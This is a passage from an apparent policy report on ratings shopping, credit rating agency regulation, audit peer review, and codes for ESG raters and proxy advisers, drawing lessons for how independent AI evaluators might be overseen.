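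Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), using a model in which each agency reports its true opinion but makes random errors. For a simple bond the errors are small, so the agencies give nearly the same rating and there is no point in shopping. As products become more complex, the ratings differ more and the highest one overstates the product's quality by more.

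If rating errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the better of two ratings is too high by about 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the best of three by about 0.85. Suppose the standard deviation is a fifth of a grade for a simple bond and two grades for a complex one. An issuer that chooses the better of two ratings then gains about a tenth of a grade on the simple bond and more than a full grade on the complex one. Developers who tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena benefited from the same effect.

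Investors who know that issuers shop for ratings can discount the published rating. But they need to know how many agencies the issuer asked, so disclosing the unused ratings matters. A code can't fix this problem by only requiring each agency to be honest, as most of IOSCO's provisions do.

### A client worth 60% of income

A small example shows how much depends on what happens to an honest rater. Suppose a rater earns 10 a year and counts income a year away at 0.9 of its present value, income two years away at 0.81, and so on. Its future is worth

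10 × (0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.9<sup>3</sup> + …) = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90

A lenient report would bring in a one-off gain of 5. With probability *p*, someone exposes it and the rater goes out of business. The expected loss from leniency is 90 × *p*, so the rater stays honest if *p* is greater than 5/90, or about 5.6%. On these numbers, even a small risk of exposure is enough for reputation to keep the rater honest.

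Now suppose that one client provides 6 of the 10 and will leave if it gets a harsh report. Honesty leaves the rater with 4 a year, which is worth 36. Leniency keeps the client and leaves it with 90 × (1 − *p*) on average. Even without the one-off gain, honesty pays only if

36 > 90 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 60%. With the gain of 5 it must be above about 66%.

Without the one-off gain, the threshold equals the client's share of income, because losing the client takes away 60% of the rater's future income, however large that is, while exposure takes away all of it with probability *p*. A more patient or more profitable rater has more to lose from exposure, but also more to lose from honesty. A more valuable reputation therefore doesn't lower this threshold, but having many small clients does. If the client provided 10% of income, the level at which IOSCO asks for disclosure,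 the probability of exposure would only have to exceed 10% for honesty to be the better choice.

The example still overstates how well reputation keeps raters honest. It assumes that exposure comes at once, but a bad rating may take years to show. If the lenient rater kept all its clients for five more years and then went out of business, those five years would be worth about 36.9, slightly more than the 36 from honesty. Exposure also rarely ends the business. If it cost the rater half its future income, leniency would still be worth at least 45, more than honesty even if exposure were certain.

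No single bank provides anywhere near 60% of a large agency's income. But the manager of a single product line, where a dozen banks are behind most of the deals, could lose a large part of the year's revenue over one decision. A client's threat to leave also has to be credible. According to the OECD, companies find it hard to change agencies because a new one needs a lot of their executives' time and sensitive information. A bank that brings a new mortgage deal every few weeks can switch more easily than a manufacturer can, so its threat is more credible.

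### Evidence on competition and on who pays

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of Fitch, which went from a minor agency to a serious rival to Moody's and S&P from the mid-1990s, and grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also tracked bond yields less closely and were worse at predicting default. The last two findings matter because higher ratings alone could mean that the agencies had previously been too strict.

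However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the question in 2015, allowing for lasting differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition inflates ordinary corporate ratings is therefore mixed. The evidence for mortgage securities is somewhat stronger. Slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as would be expected if issuers had asked several agencies and kept the most generous rating.

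The best evidence on how charging issuers affects ratings comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, then rose to match them after S&P switched. The rise came in bonds whose issuers were likely to pay high fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had most reason to be generous.

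The comparison with Moody's rules out many other explanations, such as a general improvement in the economy. The evidence still comes from a single change at one agency half a century ago. S&P's ratings could instead have risen because its earlier ones were too low, or because issuers who paid shared more information, but neither would easily explain why the rise was concentrated among the bonds that brought in higher fees.

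If who pays an agency affects its ratings, investors could pay instead of issuers. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover the same companies. A competitor with a different source of income may therefore improve the market even though another issuer-paid agency might not. Charging investors also has weaknesses. Subscribers can pass ratings on to people who haven't paid, and a large investor may want a particular rating on bonds it already owns.

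IOSCO's reviewers placed Egan-Jones in their lowest category in both 2007 and 2009 because its code addressed few of their concerns. An investor who relied only on these reviews would have preferred the three agencies with the worst record on mortgage securities. But Egan-Jones's own conduct was not exemplary. In 2013 the SEC barred it for 18 months from rating asset-backed and government securities as a registered agency, for misstating its experience.

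### Registration in the United States and Europe

In the United States, registration with the SEC replaced the old system of letters. The SEC registered the first ten agencies in the year to June 2008. An unregistered agency may still publish ratings, so registration is still legally a designation, though many clients want agencies to have it. Unlike the letters, registration comes with inspections and rules, and the SEC can suspend or revoke it.

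Some of those rules turn IOSCO's provisions into duties. IOSCO recommended in 2004 that people who work on ratings stay out of fee discussions, and SEC rules adopted after the crisis prohibit them from taking part. IOSCO asks an agency to disclose a client that provides 10% of its revenue, while the SEC prohibits a registered agency from issuing a rating that such a client has requested. In terms of the worked example, the SEC limits the client's share of revenue instead of relying on a high chance of exposure.

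The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to examine every registered agency each year and publish a summary. This provided IOSCO's third level of checking. But the SEC's first summary described faults without naming the agencies responsible (SEC, 2011). Investors couldn't tell which agencies had broken the rules and so couldn't take their business elsewhere, which meant the summaries added little to market scrutiny. The SEC was still publishing such reports in January 2025, with a section on agencies' responses to serious deficiencies (SEC, 2025).

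The European Union went further and adopted a regulation in 2009 that requires agencies established in the EU to register before issuing public ratings. This registration is in effect a licence. The European Securities and Markets Authority has supervised agencies directly since 2011 and can fine them or withdraw their registration. In 2018 it fined five Nordic banks for publishing credit research that amounted to unregistered rating, although an appeal board later cancelled the fines. In 2019 it fined companies in the Fitch group about €5.1 million for rating companies whose boards included one of Fitch's own large shareholders, but Fitch kept its registration.

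In 2013 the US Justice Department also tried to hold S&P to its public promises. It sued S&P for fraud, relying partly on the company's statements that its ratings were objective and independent of its business interests. S&P replied that such statements were puffery, meaning boasts so vague that no reasonable person would rely on them. An appeals court in New York had accepted a similar argument in a shareholders' case, but the judge in the government's case rejected it. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion, without admitting that it had broken the law. A code of conduct can become evidence against the organisation that adopted it, but in this case that took a global financial crisis and a government with subpoena power.

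Clients and investors did much less. The three large agencies still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings from agencies registered in the United States. They have lost more business to newer agencies in asset-backed securities, where the failures were worst, but far less than the loss of all business that the worked example assumes.

### The code since 2015

IOSCO revised the code again in March 2015 to take account of registration and supervision in its members' jurisdictions. IOSCO's *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2015) keeps the rule that agencies explain departures from the code, and national law still takes precedence over it. In the introduction to the 2004 version, these explanations were supposed to let "market participants and regulators" draw their own conclusions. The 2015 introduction mentions only market participants, presumably because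 regulators now had rules of their own to apply.

The revision also widened the 2008 ban on design advice from structured products to almost anything that could affect a rating, including a company's legal structure and investment plans. Another provision forbids agencies from using promises or threats about ratings to get customers. The list of conflicts of interest that an agency must manage now begins with payment by the company it rates.

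Agencies still base their published codes on IOSCO's, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, lists it among its standards (FSB's *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies*). IOSCO noted in 2009 that regulators were already using the code as a template for law, and it drew up a confidential guide to help them inspect agencies for compliance with it. An agency that works in 20 countries can comply more easily with 20 laws based on the same code than with 20 unrelated ones.

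## Peer review and reputation among audit firms

Auditors check companies' accounts, and the companies they check choose and pay them. Unlike AI evaluators, auditors need a licence. In the United States, state boards of accountancy grant and can revoke licences, the SEC can act against firms that audit public companies, and investors who lose money after a bad audit can sue. In 1977 the profession added peer review, a private check in which audit firms reviewed one another. Its record shows how much private checking adds to heavy legal penalties. AI evaluators would have little besides private checks, so weaknesses that appeared even among licensed auditors ought to worry them.

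### From conscience to peer review

In 1933 the US Senate was considering whether public companies should have to hire independent auditors. Senator Alben Barkley asked the profession's representative, Colonel Arthur Carter, "Who audits you?" Carter answered, "Our conscience." The exchange appears in *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a 2007 speech by Charles Niemeier, a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB took over from the profession's own reviewers, so Niemeier wasn't a neutral source on them.

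A few years later, managers of McKesson & Robbins turned out to have stolen from the company and hidden the theft by overstating its assets by about $20 million. The auditor, Price Waterhouse, hadn't inspected the company's inventory. It said in its defence that management had told it to skip some checks. The client had limited what its auditor could examine, as OpenAI did with the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

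Congress began to consider regulating auditors in the 1970s, after the Penn Central railway went bankrupt with little sign of trouble in its accounts and many American companies turned out to have paid bribes abroad. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) offered peer review as an alternative, overseen by a Public Oversight Board of people from outside the profession. The SEC's chief accountant, John Burton, predicted that people would see the reviews as "mutual back scratching".

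Peer review reached nearly everyone it was meant for. From 1988, AICPA members who audited public companies had to work for firms in the peer review programme. By 2002 the programme had about 1,300 member firms, which audited more than 99% of American companies registered with the SEC, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

### How a review worked

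Each audit firm had a review every three years and could choose to be reviewed by another single firm, an association of audit firms or a team appointed by the AICPA. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) examined 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. Single firms carried out 914 of them, and AICPA teams only 14.

The AICPA didn't allow two firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no case in which they had. The ban still allowed a circle in which firm A reviewed B, B reviewed C and C reviewed A. Such circles are easy to avoid with 1,300 firms. The AI Evaluator Forum had twelve members in November 2026, so its members would soon be reviewing organisations that had reviewed them.

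Reviewers interviewed staff and read the files of a sample of audits to see whether the firm had sound quality controls and followed them. They didn't repeat the audits. The AICPA also barred them from examining any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, so they couldn't review some of the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

The reviewer then gave one of four opinions:

- **Clean:** no significant weaknesses.
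- **Unmodified, with weaknesses:** more than a remote chance that the firm had failed to follow auditing standards.
- **Modified:** serious weaknesses.
- **Adverse:** very serious weaknesses. In one such case, five of the six audits that the reviewer examined were substandard.

The AICPA published the opinion and the weaknesses, but not the names of the clients whose audits were at fault. This was more than outsiders can learn about any AI evaluator today. A similar scheme for AI evaluators would need the developers' help, because most of the files a reviewer would want to read contain a developer's confidential information. Evaluators would have to ask for reviewer access when they negotiate their contracts.

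### What the profession could do to a bad auditor

The AICPA could require a firm to fix its weaknesses, and it could suspend or expel members, but it couldn't take away anyone's licence. Its ethics division had no power to demand documents or testimony, and it couldn't keep its own files out of court. So, to be fair to the accused, it waited for any lawsuit to finish before it investigated, which usually took two or three years. Its investigation then took another 18 months on average. A separate committee looked into alleged audit failures more quickly, but it kept secret the corrective measures it imposed on firms.

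Several bodies could punish an auditor, but each had some reason to wait for another to act. Following advice from an expert panel in 2000, the AICPA required firms to take action while a lawsuit over a partner's audit was pending. The firm had to dismiss the partner, take the partner off public companies' audits, or supervise the partner more closely. These restrictions lapsed if the partner moved to a firm outside the programme. State boards could have revoked the partner's licence, but some had too little money to investigate, and their national association complained to GAO that neither the AICPA nor the SEC shared information freely.

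The Public Oversight Board had little power over the peer reviews. It could watch them and comment on them, but AICPA committees ran them. Audit firms' membership dues funded the Board, and the AICPA at one point withdrew the money in a dispute over the Board's authority, as Lennox and Pittman (2010) note in *Auditing the auditors*.

The expert panel wanted the Board to set its own budget. It also wanted reviewers to regard the Board, rather than the firm under review, as their client. The AICPA rejected the second proposal, and the Board's 2001 charter capped its budget at $5.2 million a year. The Board told GAO that the AICPA and at least one of the five largest firms had suggested the cap. The Board thought it could still do its job, and the charter let it ask for more money, but it would have had to ask the profession it was investigating.

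### Andersen's clean review

In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms. Andersen's client Enron had already admitted that its past accounts were wrong. A few weeks later, Andersen disclosed that its staff had shredded documents about the Enron audit.

Deloitte's opinion may have been honest, since Andersen audited thousands of companies and a firm can have one disastrous audit and reasonable controls elsewhere. Shareholders were already suing over Enron, so the rule on lawsuits probably kept that audit out of the sample. An investor who read the clean opinion that winter would have learned nothing about the Enron audit.

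According to Niemeier, peer review never produced an adverse or qualified report on a major audit firm in 25 years. Niemeier thought reviewers had been too ready to believe that the faults they found were isolated. They had also failed to follow up on pay schemes that rewarded auditors for selling consulting to the companies they audited. Niemeier thought this was partly because the reviewers faced reviews themselves.

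On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman proposed a new body to oversee auditors, apparently after consulting the AICPA and the five largest firms but not the Board. Three days later the Board resolved to dissolve itself, and it closed on 1 May. Its last chairman, Charles Bowsher, told Congress that practising auditors shouldn't sit on its successor, even as a minority.

In July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. Firms had to register with it before they could audit public companies, and it could fine them or revoke their registration, so registration was in effect a second licence. The main differences from peer review were these:

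| | Peer review before 2003 | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the examiner | The firm under review | The PCAOB |
| Who paid for the oversight body | Audit firms, through dues | Public companies, through fees |
| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with at least 100 public clients, otherwise every three |
| Overall verdict on the firm | Public | None |
| Faults in quality controls | Public | Secret if the firm fixed them within 12 months |
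| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion from the AICPA | Loss of the right to audit public companies |

### Whether clients reacted to the reviews

If audit firms had given each other good reviews merely as favours, clients would have had no reason to pay attention to the reviews. Hilary and Lennox tested whether clients did pay attention by counting the public companies that each firm, except Andersen, gained and lost in the year after its review. They counted only cases in which a client dismissed its auditor, because a careful auditor may resign from a risky client.

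| Opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms that gained clients | Firms that lost clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 13% | 6% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% | 14% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 5% | 29% |

The pattern remained after adjusting for a firm's size, pending lawsuits and client changes in the previous year. Most of the evidence is against the explanation that clients were simply leaving firms already known to be bad. Review opinions were not significantly related to client changes in the year before a review. Clients also reacted to faults they couldn't have seen themselves, such as poor internal controls, but not to visible ones, such as missing disclosures in the accounts.

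The opinions also seem to have been generally accurate. The SEC was less likely to have taken action over the accounts of companies audited by firms with clean reviews. Firms could dispute a review in a letter to the AICPA, but none in the sample did.

However, most of these firms were small. The median firm had 25 staff and one public client, and about a third had no public clients. Three-quarters of the firms had no net change in clients, and even among the 41 that received a modified or adverse opinion, 29 had no net loss. The percentages also need care because Hilary and Lennox divided the change in clients by the number of clients plus one, so a firm that lost its only client counts as −50%. The sample included only seven national firms, and there was no bad review of a large firm to show how its clients would react.

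Reviewers were stricter when they competed with the firm under review. Hilary and Lennox counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if they had offices within a set distance of each other. A firm that wanted an easy review could therefore hire a reviewer from further away. The lack of disputes makes it less likely that competitors were unfairly harsh. For AI evaluators, this suggests that a rival in the same specialism would make a better reviewer than a friendly organisation that works on something else.

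Lennox and Pittman studied 907 cases in which an audit firm had two reviews in a row. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms (69%) changed reviewer, compared with 283 of 881 (32%) after a better one. They found only weak evidence that switching got firms a better opinion, but reviewers could see that they were about twice as likely to lose the work after a critical one. This is another form of the issuer-pays problem, because the audit firm chooses and pays its own reviewer. Researchers later ran an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat to test what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

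### What public inspection told clients

Lennox and Pittman then asked whether clients learned more from the PCAOB. They used the same method on 545 inspection reports published by the end of 2007, and found no significant relation between the faults listed in a report and the clients that the firm gained or lost afterwards. The result was the same when they counted only severe faults, dropped reports that the firm had disputed, or measured client changes from when the inspectors left instead of when the report came out.

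The PCAOB's inspection reports listed 1.34 faults on average, against 0.98 in peer reviews, although the two kinds of report counted faults differently. But the public reports made it hard to judge a firm. They listed each serious fault in the audits that inspectors had sampled, and inspectors sampled more audits at bigger firms, so a long list might mean only that the firm was large. The reports also gave no overall verdict and left out any faults in quality controls that the firm went on to fix.

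Peer reviews covered both quality controls and particular audits, so they could be used to test this explanation. Clients had reacted mainly to the overall opinion and to faults in quality controls, and much less to faults in particular audits, the only faults the PCAOB published. From 2004, peer reviewers stopped looking at public companies' audits to avoid duplicating the PCAOB's work, and public companies then paid less attention to the reviewers' opinions as well. Firms with bad reviews were also more likely to leave the programme. Clients probably knew less about their auditors after the reform.

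This doesn't show that public inspection failed to improve audits, let alone that it made them worse. An inspector with the power to close a firm can get it to fix a fault without making the fault public. Secrecy may even help, since a firm has less reason to hide its problems from an inspector who won't publish them. Lennox and Pittman also cite a study in which PCAOB reports of accounting violations were associated with lower-quality earnings at the firms' clients, while peer reviews showed no such relation. Inspectors may have been better than peer reviewers at finding bad accounts, though peer reviews may have been more useful to clients deciding which firms to avoid.

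Firms could also cheat public inspectors. In 2017 KPMG's American firm dismissed several partners after learning that staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

The PCAOB seems to have trusted the earlier peer reviews. Of the previously reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion. The share was 3% for 2005 and zero for the next two years, so the inspectors had gone first to the firms with the worst reviews. If governments ever start to inspect AI evaluators, they could use a public record of peer reviews to decide which ones to inspect first.

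An organisation that relies on market scrutiny cannot press firms privately as the PCAOB does, so it has to publish the parts of a review that clients use. For AI evaluators, those would be an overall grade and an account of the evaluator's internal controls. A list of errors in individual reports would be less useful by itself and would make the evaluators who publish most look worst.

### What happened to Andersen's clients

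When a scandal hits an American audit firm, the share prices of its other clients may fall for two reasons. Investors may trust the accounts less, which researchers call the reputation explanation. They may also expect to recover less money if the accounts are false, because an audit firm facing huge claims may be unable to pay theirs. This is called the insurance explanation. Only the reputation explanation would apply to AI evaluators, because outsiders can rarely sue them.

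Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich (2002) found that the share prices of Andersen's clients fell significantly when the firm admitted to the shredding in January 2002, and attributed the fall to Andersen's loss of reputation. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) recount in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* that Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree (2008) disputed this interpretation because other news on the same days could have moved the prices. The objection is serious because, if an audit firm has many clients in one industry, a study of a few days' prices cannot distinguish bad news about that industry from bad news about the auditor. Other researchers found negative returns among Andersen's clients outside the United States, which makes it less likely that American news explains the whole fall, but the size of the reputation effect remains uncertain.

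Clients' decisions to leave Andersen after the Enron scandal don't settle the question either, because about 95% of those that left did so after prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002. By then, they had to consider whether Andersen would survive, whatever they thought of its audits. Andersen stopped auditing public companies later that year, and it had no business left by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

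Andersen's earlier scandals had cost it much less. It had paid $27 million, including a $7 million SEC fine, to settle cases over its audits of Waste Management, $110 million over Sunbeam and $217 million over the Baptist Foundation of Arizona. Andersen began to lose clients in 2000, before the problems at Enron came out, but it was still one of the five largest firms when Deloitte reviewed it.

### ChuoAoyama in Japan

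Investors in Japan hardly ever sued auditors, so a scandal at an audit firm there is a better test of the effect of reputation alone. ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), audited the cosmetics company Kanebo. In April 2005 Kanebo revealed that it had overstated its income by about ¥200 billion ($1.9 billion) over five years. Prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices in July and later indicted three of its auditors, who pleaded guilty the following March. In May 2006 Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered the firm to suspend its audits for two months from July.

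PwC responded by opening a smaller firm, Aarata, for which it claimed higher standards. ChuoAoyama reopened under the name Misuzu.

Skinner and Srinivasan counted ChuoAoyama's clients on the main sections of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The firm had 471 in the year to March 2005 and 469 the year after. In the year after the suspension, PwC's Japanese firms had 362 between them, including 52 at Aarata, so ChuoAoyama had lost about a third of its clients and PwC almost a quarter. In most years, only about 1% of the other large firms' clients changed auditor.

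Several details suggest that the clients were looking for better audits. Larger companies and those with more room to grow, which have more to gain from credible accounts, were more likely to leave. None of the companies that left that summer followed its audit partner to a new firm. Departures also stopped once the suspension ended, so the clients were not leaving because they expected the firm to close. Departures resumed only after another client, Nikko Cordial, became involved in an accounting scandal in December 2006. PwC announced in February 2007 that it would wind up Misuzu.

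The case is weaker evidence that market scrutiny works on its own, because clients stayed while the scandal unfolded and left when a regulator suspended the audit firm. The suspension also made leaving easier, since the law required companies to have an auditor at all times, so many had to find a temporary one anyway.

The timing of annual meetings makes it hard to say how much the regulator mattered. Most Japanese companies hold their meetings in June and normally change auditor then. Almost no clients left in June 2005, two months after Kanebo disclosed the size of the fraud. But the office searches and indictments came after those meetings, and the next round took place a month after the suspension order. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the guilty pleas would have been enough to make clients leave without the suspension.

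The share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients fell too. Skinner and Srinivasan found that the fall was small but statistically significant, and thought their test might have missed part of the effect because the news came out over a long period. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, also found significant falls in share prices when news of poor audits emerged.

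PwC's reaction may be the best evidence that reputation matters. It gave up much of its Japanese business, partly to protect its name with clients elsewhere. A small evaluator has no worldwide network that would give up business to protect its name. A company like Accenture does have other business at risk, which counts in its favour as an evaluator. But that business also gives it a reason to please Anthropic.

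### KPMG and ComROAD in Germany

German law also protected auditors from most shareholder claims, though less completely. In 2002 it emerged that ComROAD, a technology company that KPMG audited, had invented most of its sales. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that the shares of KPMG's other German clients lost 3% around the main events, after allowing for market movements. The losses were larger at companies that probably needed a good audit more. More clients than usual dropped KPMG that year, most of them small and recently listed, like ComROAD.

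A 3% fall is large for companies that had done nothing wrong. But their shareholders bore the loss, and KPMG lost money only if clients left or paid lower fees. It is also unclear whether KPMG or its clients ended the relationships. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have wanted to drop small, risky clients after the scandal, which would produce the same figures.

British evidence gives less support to the idea that reputation matters. A study by Clive Lennox of audit failures in the United Kingdom between 1987 and 1994 found that clients generally didn't leave the auditors responsible. These cases suggest that a damaged reputation hurts auditors even without lawsuits, but that clients seldom leave in large numbers until a public authority has acted. No such authority oversees AI evaluators, and the developers who hire them need a strict evaluator less than a listed company needs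 a credible auditor. A listed company can borrow more cheaply if its accounts are trusted, but a developer may gain little from a harsh report and be delayed by it.

### The UK Audit Firm Governance Code

Andersen's collapse left four firms to audit most of the world's large companies, and British regulators worried about what would happen if another failed. In 2007, a group convened by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) recommended that audit firms adopt a governance code like the one for listed companies. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales published the first Audit Firm Governance Code in 2010. The FRC later took it over and revised it in 2016 and 2022.

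The code covers the Big Four and other firms with many important audit clients. It deals with how a firm runs itself, including its leadership, values and attention to the public interest. Other standards cover the conduct of individual audits. Like listed companies, firms either comply or explain why they have not, and they publish the results in a yearly transparency report.

The code's most distinctive requirement is for independent non-executives, people from outside the firm who sit on its governing bodies. A firm should have at least three, and they should form a majority on the body that oversees its work in the public interest. They should have access to the information they need, and the firm should have a procedure for serious disagreements between them and its management. Independent non-executives are useful in a partnership because everyone else on the governing bodies shares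 in the profits.

The code's weakness is that an audit firm has no outside shareholders who could vote out its board if it gave a poor explanation for departing from the code. The partners own the firm, and they choose and pay its non-executives. Companies can hire another auditor, but only a few firms can audit a large multinational.

The FRC makes up for much of this. It inspects the larger firms' audits, publishes the results for each firm, and can impose fines. It can also get firms to accept changes that no statute requires. In 2020 it asked the Big Four to separate their audit practices from the rest of their businesses by 2024 and to give independent members a majority on each audit board. All four agreed, presumably because they expected legislation if they refused.

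The code hasn't prevented serious misconduct. In 2022 a tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million because its staff had misled FRC inspectors about two audits, including one of the construction company Carillion, which collapsed in 2018. The FRC fined KPMG another £21 million in 2023 for failures in its Carillion audits. KPMG had independent non-executives throughout, but they don't read audit files and could hardly have spotted a false document. KPMG did report the deception itself, but inspectors and fines dealt with the misconduct, and it's hard to say what the code contributed.

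AI evaluators could also appoint outsiders to their boards as non-executives, at little cost. They might be most useful before an evaluator signs a contract, when its managers are tempted to accept a veto over publication in return for access. If the managers went ahead anyway, the non-executives could resign and explain why. The FRC could follow up such a resignation at an audit firm by demanding documents, but at an AI evaluator a journalist or funder would have to ask for them, and the evaluator could refuse.

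## Codes for ESG raters and proxy advisers

ESG raters grade companies and investments on environmental, social and governance matters, such as carbon emissions or the make-up of a board. Proxy advisers advise shareholders on how to vote at company meetings. For years both trades worked under voluntary codes, and in most countries neither needed a licence. One American company, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), does both. The European Union and the United Kingdom have now decided that ESG raters need permission to operate, but have left proxy advisers under their code.

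### Japan's list of endorsers

Investors can eventually test a credit rating against defaults, but they have no such test for an ESG rating, which depends on what the rater chose to measure and how it weighted each item. They therefore need to know what method the rater used and whether it also sells services to the companies it rates.

IOSCO, which wrote the credit rating code, turned to ESG raters in *Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Ratings and Data Products Providers* (2021). The report made ten recommendations after a consultation that drew 61 responses, according to Faraj. It suggested that regulators consider encouraging the industry to develop and follow common voluntary standards, Kenway reports in *IOSCO firms up proposals for tighter controls of ESG ratings*.

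Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) published a draft code, *The Code of Conduct for ESG Evaluation and Data Providers* (2022), in July 2022. The agency received 209 comments from 45 people and organisations, according to Sustainable Investor's *Japan finalises code of conduct for ESG data providers*, and finished the code in December. Its six principles cover quality, staff, independence and conflicts of interest, transparency, confidentiality, and communication with the companies being assessed.

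The code works on a comply-or-explain basis. A rater that endorses it says so on its own website and notifies the agency, which publishes the names (FSA, 2022). The list had 28 organisations by the end of 2024 (GRC Report, *Japan's FSA Voluntary Code of Conduct Gains Ground in ESG Evaluation*) and 30 by June 2026 (GRC Report, *Thirty ESG Evaluation & Data Providers Back Japan FSA's ESG Code*). These totals don't show how many raters have not endorsed the code, because nobody has to register before rating companies in Japan.

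Endorsers are supposed to explain how they comply with each principle or why they don't. ISS's *Endorsement Statement for ESG Evaluation and Data Products* goes through the principles one by one and is 30 pages long. CDP (2023), a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies, outlined how it complied with the parts of the code that applied to its work. If all 30 endorsers wrote as much as ISS, an investor would have to read 900 pages to compare them.

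The FSA's list could save investors some of that work if it identified which explanations lacked detail, but the agency committed only to publishing the names of those who had endorsed the code. There seems to be no published review of the statements' quality. When the code was a draft, the investor network PRI recommended requiring supporters to report which principles they complied with and how. The FSA asked for such reports but kept the code voluntary.

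Britain got a similar code in December 2023, written by a working group that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had called for. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body, hosts the code and lists the signatories. The code's clearest effect so far came two years later, when the FCA drew on it to propose binding rules.

### Why the EU and the UK chose authorisation

Authorisation, as the EU and UK call it, is a licence in the sense used here, because a rater without it must stop. The two regimes are at different stages:

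| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Regulation published 12 December 2024 | Legislation of October 2025; final FCA rules published 3 November 2026 |
| Regime applies from | 2 July 2026 | 29 June 2028 |
| Applications | Larger existing raters had until 2 November 2026 | Open on 24 June 2027 |
| Supervisor | European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | FCA |
| Position in December 2026 | Existing raters that applied on time may continue until ESMA decides | Raters don't yet need permission |

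The EU dates come from Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources* and *ESMA issues statement on publication or distribution of ESG ratings*. Small raters can use a temporary regime if they notify ESMA, but ESMA warns that those that don't must stop their activities.

The reasons the FCA gave in *PS26/22* were growing concerns about the quality, transparency, independence and consistency of ratings. Its research found that 55% of users worried about how raters built their ratings and 48% about transparency. *Regulating the Raters* (Cindrak, 2026) adds that 40% saw inadequate governance and 26% had concerns about conflicts of interest. The FCA published this research two years after the British code, so the code hadn't resolved users' concerns. Without an earlier survey for comparison, it is unclear whether the code had reduced them.

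Britain and the EU started towards a licence before they could have seen whether a British code worked, so the decision to regulate wasn't really a verdict on the code. In June 2023, six months before the code was published, the Treasury's consultation on regulating ESG raters closed and the European Commission proposed its regulation. The industry offered little opposition, and the FCA reports that 95% of those who responded to the British consultation supported regulation.

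The final British rules show what a licence can add. According to Legal 500's *FCA Publishes Final Rules For Regulation Of ESG Rating Providers* (2026), raters must prevent or manage their conflicts of interest, including those that come from how they charge, and disclosing them is not enough. They must warn a company before first publishing a rating of it and give it at least two business days to consider the information. The rules cover any product that has an established methodology and a defined ranking system and meets the other conditions, whatever its seller calls it. Without that provision, a rater could avoid the rules by renaming its ratings "data". An AI evaluator might likewise try to avoid a licensing regime by calling an audit a "research collaboration".

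But a licence doesn't make ratings correct or even comparable, and the FCA doesn't prescribe a methodology. Cindrak, writing for the British proxy adviser Minerva, objected to a proposal that raters disclose their assumptions about which issues are "material". Some raters treat only issues that affect a company's finances as material, while others also include the company's effects on the world. If the rules don't define the word, two raters can disclose their assumptions in full and leave users no better able to compare their ratings. The same could happen if AI evaluators had to disclose whether they had "sufficient access".

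### The Best Practice Principles for proxy advisers

Proxy advisers work fast and on a large scale. ISS covered about 51,500 shareholder meetings in 2024 with roughly 420 full-time research staff, or more than 120 meetings per person. Companies complain about mistakes in the advisers' reports and about the advisers' influence over votes on directors and executive pay.

Investors pay for a proxy adviser's advice, rather than the companies it covers. But the adviser may also sell consulting to those companies, which gives it a reason to favour a client's board. It may also advise on a shareholder resolution that one of its investor clients has proposed.

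In 2013 the European Securities and Markets Authority came out in favour of self-regulation for proxy advisers (Melis, 2019, *Best Practice Principles for Shareholder Voting, Research & Analysis*). Advisers published the first Best Practice Principles in 2014. The current version, from 2019, has three principles, which cover service quality, conflicts of interest, and communication with companies, the media and the public. Advisers are supposed to "apply and explain", meaning they follow all three and describe how.

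Under the principle on conflicts of interest, advisers should publish their general policy but need to disclose actual conflicts only to their clients. This suits a service that investors buy, but it would suit AI evaluation badly because most people who rely on an evaluator's report aren't the evaluator's clients.

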